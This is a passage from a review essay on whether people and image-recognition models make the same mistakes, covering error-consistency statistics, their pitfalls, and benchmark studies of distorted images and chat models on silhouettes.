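The last of these numbers conflicts with the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that image-recognition models agree with one another more than people do. Qian and colleagues think the conflict arises partly from how the earlier study obtained the models' answers. The models had learned 1,000 narrow categories, including many breeds of dog, and the study averaged the probabilities of all the breeds to get a probability for "dog". On line drawings, this made the models choose some categories far too often, so they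 shared many mistakes. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on each model's internal activity, accuracy rose, the bias toward those categories shrank and κ between models fell substantially.

The new classifier may not be the fairer test. Geirhos and colleagues describe averaging as the optimal way to combine the probabilities, and a model's habits are part of how it behaves in use. A classifier trained on line drawings also gives the model experience the original lacked. Qian and colleagues accept that κ and their measure can complement each other, since κ includes shared habits and theirs leaves them out.

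They also suggest that unequal accuracy may explain why models trained on larger datasets seemed more human-like in studies that used κ. Those models are better at recognising distorted images, which brings their accuracy closer to people's and raises the limit on κ. Their decision variable correlation with the monkeys was 0.24, slightly lower than that of models trained on less data. All of this evidence comes from monkeys' brain activity, not people's answers, and the main dataset has only two animals.

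### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A few mistakes in the answer key can raise κ considerably. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, and a person and a model both give the true answer to all five. If each independently misses 15 of the other 95, they will share 2.4 real misses on average. The key's mistakes add 5 false shared misses, which raises κ from about 0 to 0.21.

Mistakes in the answer key can raise κ, most of all when the person and the model are both highly accurate. If both answer all 100 questions correctly but the key is wrong on two, they each score 98% and κ is 1. A wrong key can also lower κ if the person makes the same mistake as whoever wrote it, because the model's correct answer is then marked wrong while the person's wrong answer is marked right.

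Some items have more than one reasonable answer. If a photograph shows a dog in a car and the answer key lists "car", everyone who answers "dog" is marked wrong. The pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture are deliberately ambiguous, and a model that names the texture is marked wrong only because the researchers chose shape as the right answer.

One way to find doubtful labels is to look for items where the most common human answer differs from the answer key. Someone still has to check each one, because most people may be wrong.

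### Too few people, and one answer each

These comparisons often include few people. Ten people took part in the experiments with line drawings and silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, and each saw 160 images. Only two people viewed the ordinary photographs.

Athreya and Malladi reused the silhouette answers in their own test of 80 images, and a few of the newest models reached the human–human ceiling. Their confidence intervals come from resampling only the images, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of the ten people. Some pairs of people agreed far more than others, so a different group might well have produced a higher or lower ceiling.

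Differences in accuracy between people also lower the ceiling on κ. The least accurate of the ten was right on 59% of the silhouettes and the most accurate on 84%, and two people with those scores can't have a κ above 0.43.

Each person usually sees an image only once, so we can't tell whether a mistake was a slip or a real difficulty. Suppose someone gets 20 of 100 questions wrong: 10 that are always too hard for them, and 10 others at random through slips. If they took the test twice, they would miss about 11 of the same questions both times, and κ between the two attempts would be only 0.44. A model that missed the same 10 hard questions and made 10 random slips of its own would also have a κ of about 0.44 with this person. If it missed only the 10 hard questions, κ would still be only about 0.62. Wolff and colleagues point out that when people have longer to look at each image, slips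 make up more of their mistakes, so the pattern of mistakes is more erratic.

### Uses that hold up

κ can still show that two answerers share more mistakes than independent ones would. To test this, Klein and colleagues simulate many pairs of independent answerers with about the observed accuracies, and count how often κ is at least as far from zero as in the real data. When they compared CLIP with people in the 2021 benchmark, the result was statistically significant for most kinds and strengths of distortion. Such a result doesn't explain why the mistakes coincide, which could be because of a shared habit or a bad label.

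The gap between people and image-recognition models is also fairly well supported, although unequal accuracy probably exaggerated it. Wolff and colleagues blurred the benchmark's images before showing them to a model from the OpenCLIP family. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as people's average, and its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Blurring also removes fine detail that people can't see in a fifth of a second, so matching the accuracy is probably not the only reason κ rose. It's hard to be sure that the remaining difference of 0.06 is real, because most of the image sets had only four to six human observers.

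κ is a poor basis for ranking models with similar scores, or for comparing results from tests on which the gaps in accuracy are different. A reader who knows both accuracies can at least work out the highest possible score. A κ of 0.25 sounds low, but for a model at 95% and a person at 75% it is almost the maximum.

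## Do people and vision models misrecognise the same images?

People and vision models miss the same images more often than they would by chance, but a person's mistakes usually overlap more with another person's than with a model's. Models have become much more accurate since 2014, which has made their mistakes more human-like mainly on images where they used to do worse than people. Gains beyond human accuracy haven't reliably made their mistakes more human-like.

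### One annotator and GoogLeNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for several years research teams competed to build the software that sorted them best. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, with a person who had practised on 500 photographs. Both labelled the same 1,500 new photographs, choosing five categories for each, and an answer counted as right if the true category was among the five. The person took about a minute per photograph and could see 13 example pictures of every category.

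The person missed 5.1% of the photographs and GoogLeNet missed 6.8%. Both missed the same 30 photographs, while the person alone missed 46 and GoogLeNet alone missed 72. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared only about five, so the same photographs did tend to be hard for both (κ is about 0.30). But each correctly labelled most of the photographs the other missed.

People and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistake. According to *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), a paper on a later model, people mostly made mistakes because they couldn't tell similar categories apart, such as the 120 kinds of dog, or didn't know that a category existed. A second person, who practised on only 100 photographs, got 12% of 258 wrong, and nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category. GoogLeNet can't overlook a category, because it calculates a score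 for all 1,000 categories for each image.

People could take several minutes to identify a single breed of dog or species of bird or monkey, but animals were among the easier subjects for the models. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result from any contest entry for each category and found an average accuracy of 97.0% for natural objects and 92.8% for man-made ones. The hardest categories for the models included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants.

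The model in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* missed 4.94% of the test photographs, compared with 5.1% for a person. The researchers believed this was the first published result to beat people on ImageNet, but the human figure was one person's score, and the difference is two or three photographs in a sample of 1,500. They also warned that the result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, since software still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people.

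### When shape and texture disagree

People and standard models both correctly recognise about 96% of ordinary photographs from 16 broad categories, which leaves few mistakes to compare. In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues therefore concentrated on altered images, including 1,280 of the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Ten people saw each of these pictures for 200 milliseconds. The models were convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters across them, and all were trained on ImageNet photographs.

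On these pictures, κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, partly because of the network's low accuracy. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates, did no better, with a κ of 0.066 with people. AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012, scored 0.080. Even the highest κ between CORnet-S and any one person was lower than the lowest κ between two people.

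CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other. Networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another on all three kinds of altered image, and the highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks with quite different designs. Part of this agreement probably came from how the researchers converted the networks' 1,000 narrow categories into 16 broad ones, as Qian and colleagues later argued.

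Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether the networks that did best on ImageNet made more human-like mistakes. They found no relationship on line drawings or on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. On silhouettes, the better networks agreed more with people, but they were usually also closer to people's accuracy, since people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. On ordinary photographs, the better networks agreed less with people, though only two people had labelled them.

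### Larger models and more data

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Klein and colleagues later reanalysed this benchmark. People sat in a darkened room, and a burst of visual noise followed each image to stop them processing it further.

The 52 models differed in design, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from about a million images to 940 million. Some were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other, while convolutional networks build up from small neighbourhoods of the image.

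A vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average across the 17 sets, and Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million, was more accurate than people by a wide margin. The size of the training set affected accuracy more than the model's design did.

More accurate models made more human-like mistakes on only five of the 17 image sets: sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, blurred images, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. On these, people were still more accurate than the best models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On the other 12, including rotated, noisy and low-contrast images, the best models were more accurate than people, and κ with people did not rise with a model's accuracy.

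Unequal accuracy limits κ, and this alone would produce roughly this split, because a better model comes closer to people's accuracy on the five sets but moves further from it on the other 12. Part of the improvement on the five sets therefore probably comes from closer accuracy rather than a more human way of recognising things.

On sketches, most models' mistakes resembled other models' mistakes far more than people's. But CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures with captions, and a network trained on 940 million images both agreed more with people than with the standard models. Geirhos and colleagues had not found any model that did this before.

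Averaged over all 17 sets, CLIP also came closest to people in κ, while Noisy Student did poorly despite training on a similar number of images. It's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the training data, because Noisy Student's accuracy was so far above people's that its κ couldn't have been very high.

### Images that are hard for models but not for people

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, studied models trained on people's labels, including the wrong ones. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Crowdsourcing workers had given each photograph three labels, and between 81.9% and 82.8% of these were right. The researchers trained 13 models on 40,000 of the labelled photographs, using methods designed to cope with wrong labels, and tested them on another 10,000. All 13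 models were more accurate than the workers, with scores between 84.5% and 90.0%.

Liu and colleagues found that models tended to give the same wrong answers as one another, even when they were trained on different workers' labels or had different network designs. People's wrong answers matched one another's less often, and matches between people and models seemed weaker still. But the statistically significant differences they describe are between model–model pairs and the other two kinds of pair, so their study is weaker evidence that people's mistakes resemble one another's more than they resemble models' mistakes.

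The researchers rated each test photograph by the share of 12 models that got it right, then measured the accuracy of the remaining model and of people. The remaining model's accuracy rose in step with the rating, with a slope of 1.00. For people the slope was 0.08, so they were only about eight percentage points more accurate on photographs that all 12 models got right than on photographs that none did. When the researchers used a model's own confidence as the rating, the slopes were 1.00 for the model and 0.11 for people. People were more accurate than the models on the photographs the models were least confident about.

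When Liu and colleagues instead rated difficulty by how long people took to label a photograph, or by how much a group of at least 47 people disagreed about it, both models and people did worse on the harder photographs. So photographs that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too, but many that are hard for models are not much harder for people.

Carelessness may explain part of this. Workers who label photographs quickly for money sometimes get easy ones wrong, and those slips are unrelated to how hard a photograph is for a model. They would flatten the slope for people even if the same photographs were hard for both people and models.

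### Chat models and silhouettes

Most of the models in these studies could only sort pictures into categories, but the silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi included 23 commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, which answer questions about images in text.

People averaged 72% on the silhouettes, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Only four of those 34 matched people's pattern of errors at least as closely as people matched each other's (κ = 0.489). The median κ for the other 30 was 78% of that value.

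| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| *Ten people* | *71.9%* | *0.489 (average pair)* |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

SigLIP and CLIP both learned from images paired with text. SigLIP was more accurate, but CLIP's mistakes were more like people's. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was only 0.38.

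Even this weak correlation seems to come mostly from the less accurate models. The published κ scores average 0.28 for the 11 models that were less accurate than people, 0.41 for the 16 that were slightly more accurate than people (72% to 79%), and 0.40 for the ten most accurate. On silhouettes, then, models' mistakes seem to become more human-like as accuracy rises to about the human level, and to change little after that.

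Newer models weren't reliably more human-like either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, but the later Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were well below the ceiling. These differences may not mean much, because the test has only 80 images. Opus 4.6 named 62 of them correctly and Opus 4.8 named 63, so the gap of 0.20 in κ depends on which silhouettes each one missed. If Opus 4.6 had correctly named one silhouette that all ten people missed, and had instead missed one that all ten got right, its κ would have fallen by about 0.066, so three such swaps would have closed the gap. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 also includes the ceiling, and Athreya and Malladi read its score as matching people's agreement with one another, not exceeding it.

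The human answers are another weak point. They come from a 2019 paper and are public, so a model's training data may have included the images, or even people's responses to them. Training on the correct names would raise a model's accuracy without necessarily raising κ, while training on people's answers could raise κ directly. The low scores of the later Claude models are some evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out.

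The people also saw each silhouette only briefly, while the models had no such limit. GPT-5.4-Pro's score is based on 74 silhouettes because the researchers left out six for which it gave no usable answer.

A high κ on silhouettes is weak evidence that a model will agree with people on other visual tasks. When Athreya and Malladi asked models which of three objects was least like the others, Opus 4.6 matched the most common human choice 40% of the time, barely more than the 39% it would have scored by always answering "1". GPT-5.5, which had a lower κ on silhouettes, matched it 56% of the time.

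### Mild and severe distortion

A single average over many kinds of distorted image can hide large differences, because a distortion may barely affect people at one strength and make images unrecognisable at another. In their 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues grouped images by how hard they are for people. They took 14 of the 17 sets in the 2021 benchmark and treated each strength of each distortion as a separate condition, with four people in each. The difficulty score for a condition is

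score = (*l*₁ − *l*₀) / *s*₀

where *l*₁ is the average result for distorted images, *l*₀ is the average for undistorted images, and *s*₀ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. The results are logits, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), where *a* is a person's accuracy. This transformation spreads out accuracies that are bunched close to 100%. For undistorted images the average logit was about 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89%, and the standard deviation was about 0.28. If people's accuracy fell to 50%, the logit would be 0 and the score about −7.6.

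A statistical model sorted the conditions into four groups. In one group, people did about as well as on undistorted images. The other three were mild distortion, severe distortion, and chance-level images, which the researchers excluded.

The pattern of people's mistakes depended much more on how difficult the images were than on the type of distortion. Under mild distortion, people tended to miss the same images and often gave the same wrong answers, which suggests that the distortion made an object look like something else in particular. Under severe distortion, their mistakes varied more from person to person.

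Xu and colleagues then compared people with 31 models of three kinds: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision–language models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and text together. For each model, they averaged its error consistency and its misclassification agreement with people, then divided that average by people's agreement with one another.

| Distortion | More human-like mistakes | Less human-like mistakes |
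|---|---|---|
| Mild | Vision–language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision–language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and vision transformers, but this appears to be a mistake. The results, abstract and discussion all match the table, and the differences between the two columns are statistically significant.

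Under mild distortion, vision transformers resembled people least, even though they usually had higher accuracy than convolutional networks on undistorted images. They did better than convolutional networks only on blurred images. Under severe distortion, convolutional networks' mistakes had almost nothing in common with people's, and their κ with people was close to zero on blurred and noisy images.

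Unequal accuracy could explain some of this reversal, because Xu and colleagues matched the conditions by difficulty for people but didn't match the models' accuracy. It probably isn't the full explanation, because misclassification agreement, which doesn't have the limits that affect κ, also fell to very low values for convolutional networks under severe distortion.

Overall, none of the 31 models agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another. The models were mostly older and didn't include chat models like those that reached the ceiling on silhouettes, so this result contradicts the silhouette results less than it seems to. These studies didn't test such chat models on the full range of distortions.

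### Which category gets mistaken for which

A person or model may call wolves dogs more often than it calls dogs wolves. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked for such one-way mistakes in about 83,000 human answers to distorted images and in the answers of convolutional networks to the same kinds of image. With 16 categories there are 120 possible pairs, and they calculated two numbers from each confusion matrix:

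- Breadth is the share of the pairs in which the two rates of confusion differ at all.
- Strength is the average size of the difference, counting only those pairs.

If a model calls 30% of wolves dogs and 10% of dogs wolves, this pair counts towards breadth, and its difference of 0.20 goes into the average for strength.

| Group | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All models | 0.535 | 0.141 |
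| Models trained on one kind of distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Models trained on a mixture of noise-like distortions | 0.583 | 0.025 |

In about 85 of the 120 pairs of categories, people mistook one category for the other slightly more often than the reverse. Models did this in about 64 pairs, but the difference between the two directions was on average more than three times as large. When models were wrong, they tended to give the same few answers, and these changed with the type of distortion. People's most common wrong answer was usually the same across distortions.

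Three standard networks did not differ significantly from people in accuracy, but their one-way confusions were still significantly stronger overall. Models trained on distorted images, with either one kind of distortion or a mixture, also differed from people. They were more accurate, and their one-way confusions were weaker but spread over fewer pairs.

The result for strength is more secure than the result for breadth. Any difference between the two rates counts towards breadth, however small, so breadth grows with the number of answers and mistakes. Individual people had lower breadth than the group as a whole, which Caglar and colleagues attribute to each person giving fewer answers. Each person's average strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, well below the 0.121 to 0.154 for the standard networks and those trained on distorted images.

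The researchers repeated the comparison with 15 newer image-recognition models, and every family of models still had narrower and stronger one-way confusions than people. This included CLIP and the other models ranked as most human-like on error consistency, which had a breadth of 0.495, against 0.923 for people in the same data. (The numbers are higher here because the researchers pooled different strengths of each distortion.) A model can therefore miss many of the same images as people but mistake them for different things.

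Caglar and colleagues also argue that the pattern of confusions affects how well a person or model keeps categories apart as images get worse. In their simulations, many slight one-way tendencies preserved more information about the true category than a few strong ones, even at the same accuracy. In the real data, though, the link between one-way confusions and this ability mostly disappeared once they controlled for accuracy, so the support for their argument comes mainly from the simulations. The comparison with people also covers only 16 broad categories, because no matching human data exist for larger sets.

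## Who copes better with distorted or unfamiliar images?

In 2018, people were better than models at recognising images with almost every kind of distortion researchers tried. By 2025, the best models matched or beat people on most of a new set of distortions, though models and people still tended to get different images wrong. Part of the change comes from training data, since a distortion that was unfamiliar to models in 2018 may be common in the images they learn from today.

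### Twelve distortions in 2018

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three convolutional networks that recognise ordinary photographs about as well as people do. They altered photographs in twelve ways, most of them at several strengths, and collected 82,880 answers in a laboratory. Five or six people took part in each experiment, except the one on colour, which had three. As in the picture tests described earlier, each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and people then chose one of 16 categories.

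People and the networks did about equally well when the researchers removed or changed the colours. People did slightly better on low-contrast images and much better on noisy, blurred and rotated ones.

As the images got worse, each network's wrong answers also became concentrated in a few of the 16 categories, while people kept using all 16 about equally often. ResNet-152, one of the three networks, called almost every very noisy image a bottle, and it called many images with another kind of noise dogs or birds. When the researchers chose answers at random according to the network's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, the answers became more varied but far less accurate.

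In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on distorted images from the start. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but did very badly on others. The clearest example involves salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on the first did no better than guessing on the second. The researchers had no measurements of people on salt-and-pepper noise, so their belief that people would do about equally well on both is based on informal comparisons.

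People have a lifetime of experience with rain, fog and poor light, which may help them with distortions in general. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that many of these exact distortions were new to everyone in the experiments. People can therefore recognise objects through a distortion without having practised on it.

### A second set of ordinary photographs

Models can lose accuracy even on undistorted photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

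If the new photographs were simply harder, people should have done worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Five people labelled 1,000 photographs from each set, mixed in random order, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

The researchers first corrected the scoring. About 18% of the original photographs, such as a picture of a laptop on a desk, have more than one correct label, but ImageNet accepts only one. Three of the researchers reviewed every answer that 72 models had given for about 40,000 photographs and accepted any correct label.

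| | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| FixRes (best model) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Labeller A (least accurate) | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Labeller E (most accurate) | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five labellers' scores changed by less than a point between the original photographs and the new ones, while the models lost between 5 and 8 points. Training on a billion Instagram photographs didn't prevent the drop for FixRes, which was practically tied with labeller D on the original photographs but five points behind on the new ones. Labeller A went from 3.6 points behind FixRes to 1.5 points ahead, although a lead that small could be chance with 1,000 photographs.

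All five labellers had co-written the paper and had trained for about two months. While labelling, they could look at 100 example photographs per category and a guide they had written. Three of them had also seen the test photographs and their labels at least six months earlier. This earlier exposure probably doesn't explain the result, because the two who had never seen them both scored higher than the best model. The experiment shows that a steady score on both sets is possible, but it doesn't show how an untrained person would do.

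People and models also failed on different photographs. The ten photographs that all five labellers missed showed nine dogs and a monkey. All 72 models missed another group of 27, and 19 of those showed objects such as a cup or a nail. Only two photographs were in both groups. On the 590 categories of objects, the best labeller was right more than 99% of the time on both test sets, while the best model was right 95% of the time on one and 89% on the other.

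These results also cast doubt on the 2015 claim that a model had beaten people on ImageNet. Shankar and colleagues found that their five labellers were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than models from that time.

### Why ImageNet-C stopped being unfamiliar

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects such as snow, and digital damage such as heavy compression to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. It became the standard test of whether a model could handle unfamiliar images, because models at that time mostly learned from clean ImageNet photographs.

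Developers then began to train models on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blurred, snowy and badly compressed pictures are common. *LAION-C*, which introduces a newer test, reports that searching one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions and related terms easily turned up images with similar damage. A high score on ImageNet-C might therefore mean only that a model was trained on these distortions, as the networks in the 2018 experiment were.

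A model that handles blur well is useful whatever the reason, but its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a distortion it has not seen before. The same doubt applies to the high scores on the 2021 benchmark of altered images.

### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C uses distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. Its images differ more from LAION's than ImageNet-C's do, scoring about 70 against 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections. The researchers also cite models' lower scores on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that the images are unfamiliar, because a test can be hard for other reasons. A photograph covered in 1,200 small patches is hard to recognize partly because very little of the object is visible.

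The test has 16 broad categories with 273 photographs in each. Each photograph is distorted in six ways at five strengths, which gives 131,040 images. Nineteen students from one university each labelled 600 of these images, giving 11,400 answers in total. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and another two seconds to click on a category, and earned a bonus for doing well. The researchers tested 58 image-recognition models, and also ran the chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48,000 of the images.

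The table shows accuracy averaged over all five strengths. The last column shows the highest score among the 18 models with full results in the paper, so the scores don't all come from the same model.

| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
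| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares much lighter or darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches from other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
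| All six | | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

The best person was slightly ahead on mosaics and level with the best model on glitched images. People also beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Models were far ahead on the other three distortions. Overall, nine of the 18 models did better than the average person, and four did better than the best person. Older models were far behind. A ResNet-50 that gets 81% on ordinary ImageNet photographs got 20% on this test.

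The overall average depends on which distortions the researchers included. A test with more mosaics and fewer covered images would have favored people. The researchers also adjusted the strengths so that, at the highest one, either people or a particular vision transformer would be guessing. The results for single distortions are therefore more informative than the average.

Some of the model scores are also uncertain. For one large vision transformer, the paper reports 64% on geometric shapes, but its separate scores for the five distortion strengths average 12%. For stickers, it reports 25%, but the average is 45%. The two figures agree for the other four distortions, so the error may be limited to shapes and stickers, which are among the distortions where models lead people by the most.

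*LAION-C* also tests whether the distorted images still contain enough information to be recognised. The researchers trained the same vision transformer further on about 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 45% to 81% on mosaics, and both final scores were well above the best person's. This matches the 2018 finding that a model can easily beat people on a distortion it has been trained on.

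### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

The LAION-C paper concludes that models have caught up with people in accuracy without becoming more human-like. Its evidence is the κ mentioned earlier between models and people, which is 0.15 to 0.45 in the appendix but 0 to 0.4 in the main text. Unequal accuracy doesn't explain these values, because a model with 67.5% accuracy and a group of people with 47% could still have a κ of about 0.60.

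It's hard to say how far these values are from normal human agreement. Each image received only one human answer, so there is no way to calculate how much people agree with each other.

The κ values may also overstate how much people and models agree about individual images, because the researchers compared each model with a single list of all the human answers, which mixes mild and severe distortions. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of the mild images right and 20% of the severe ones, and half of the images are mild. Even if their mistakes within each half are independent, κ over the whole list is 0.36, because severe images are harder for both.

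The chat models' wrong answers show the difference more directly. When GPT-4o got a sticker image wrong, it typically named something on one of the stickers and missed the larger picture behind them. It also called a mosaic of a piece of fruit a butterfly, because it saw butterflies in the small pictures that made it up. Gemini 1.5 Pro made similar mistakes on the stickers. These are only examples, and both models are now several generations old, so current chat models may not make the same mistakes.

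### The evidence from 2026

Three studies from 2026 test newer models or other kinds of unfamiliar image, but they say less about people.

*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tests whether models can identify how an image is distorted, rather than what it shows. Each of the 13,500 questions offers four combinations of a distortion and its strength, such as "moderate Gaussian blur". The best of 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 51.6%.

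Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions. They averaged 60.2% individually, and their majority vote scored 65.7%, which the researchers present as slightly better than the best model. But the majority score leaves out 23 images on which no two people agreed. Counting those as wrong lowers it to about 60%, slightly below the best model. With so few people and images, the result is best read as a tie.

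Although people and models tied overall, their results differed between distortions. People always recognised rotation and Gaussian blur, and they were right on 83% of images that had been through a noise-removal filter, compared with an average of 26% for the models. These figures are very rough, because the 256 images covered 27 distortions, which leaves only about nine images for each. Both people and models misjudged the strength of a distortion more often than its type. These results don't show whether people or models would be better at recognising the object in the image.

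An object can also be unfamiliar because of where it is. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They measured how related an object and a background were by how similarly ten image-recognition models represent their categories. They tested 35 models, and accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones.

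The models also used the background when there was no object at all. Six representative models named the missing object's category correctly 13% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. This fits *LAION-C*'s suggestion that models did well on heavily covered images by recognising what was left of the background. Bersch and colleagues tested only models in their main experiments, so they can't say whether people cope better with strange backgrounds. They also haven't tested whether their measure of distance matches what people would consider unrelated.

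The newest models appear in Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, who tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks. These are Astra's scores on some of the tasks closest to recognition, with the human scores for comparison:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
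| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

People still do better than models on most of these benchmarks, and by a wide margin on visual recognition and microscope images. The margins are partly due to the choice of tests, because Rasheed and colleagues favoured benchmarks on which current models still have room to improve. They also took the human scores from the benchmarks' own reports instead of testing people themselves, so the people come from different groups and worked under different conditions.

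The survey shows that people still lead on some hard visual tasks. But its 55 benchmarks don't include ImageNet-C or LAION-C, so it can't show whether Astra would keep the lead that earlier models had on covered or unevenly lit images.

### Viewing time and forced choice

The three studies with the most careful human data gave people very different amounts of time and different sets of answers.

| Study | Time to look at each image | Categories to choose from | Result |
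|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | 0.2 seconds | 16 | People ahead on most distortions |
| Shankar and colleagues | No fixed limit (median 26 seconds) | 1,000 | People steadier on new photographs |
| *LAION-C* | 2.5 seconds | 16 | Best models level or ahead on most distortions |

Viewing time alone can't explain why people lost their lead. They were ahead in 2018, when they had only a fifth of a second per image, and behind on several distortions in 2025, when they had more than ten times as long. The images and models also changed, and none of these studies varied the viewing time while keeping the images the same, so it's unclear how many more of the LAION-C images people would have recognised with half a minute each. Extra time might help with a mosaic, where the viewer has to ignore the small pictures and find the large one, but it can't reveal an object that is almost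 completely covered.

The labelling times in the 2020 experiment don't settle this either. Labellers were more accurate on photographs that took them a minute or less, but this doesn't mean that working faster helped, because they took longer over difficult photographs, and the models also did worse on those.

The choice of categories also affects the comparison. When Shankar and colleagues left out dog breeds, the labellers' accuracy on the original photographs rose by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 0.6 for the best model. In a test with 16 broad categories, people only have to label a dog as "dog", which removes one of their main weaknesses.

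Forced choice also rewards good guesses. With 16 categories, someone who sees nothing in the image will be right about 6% of the time. If the average person in LAION-C either recognised the object in a sticker image or guessed blindly, a score of 29% means that they recognised about 24% of the objects. A model that can use what remains of the background will guess better than chance. If it answers "fish" because the background contains water, it gets the same credit as a model that recognised the fish, but the same guess will be wrong when the object is a boat.

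## Do people and language models find the same questions hard?

Questions that many people get wrong tend to be harder for language models too, but the correlation between human and model difficulty is typically only about 0.3 to 0.4. It reaches 0.67 for short puzzles about everyday events and falls to 0.13 for a medical exam. To calculate it, researchers need to know how many people miss each question, so they rely on tests that many people have taken.

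### Student exams

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the SAT, an American college admission test. In one experiment, the models saw each question with its correct answer and estimated how hard students would find it. In the other, they answered the questions themselves, and the researchers ranked the questions by how many models got them wrong.

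These tests measure different abilities. A teacher can know that fractions confuse ten-year-olds without being confused by them.

| Exam | Questions | Correlation of students' difficulty with models' estimates (average model) | Correlation of students' difficulty with models' wrong answers | Questions that over 90% of models got right | The same, for the hardest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
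| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On each of the four exams, the average model's own mistakes and its estimates of difficulty have practically the same correlation with students' difficulties. Li and colleagues conclude that the mistakes match even less well than the estimates, but this is true only in comparison with the best estimators, such as GPT-4.1, whose correlation averaged 0.44 over the four exams.

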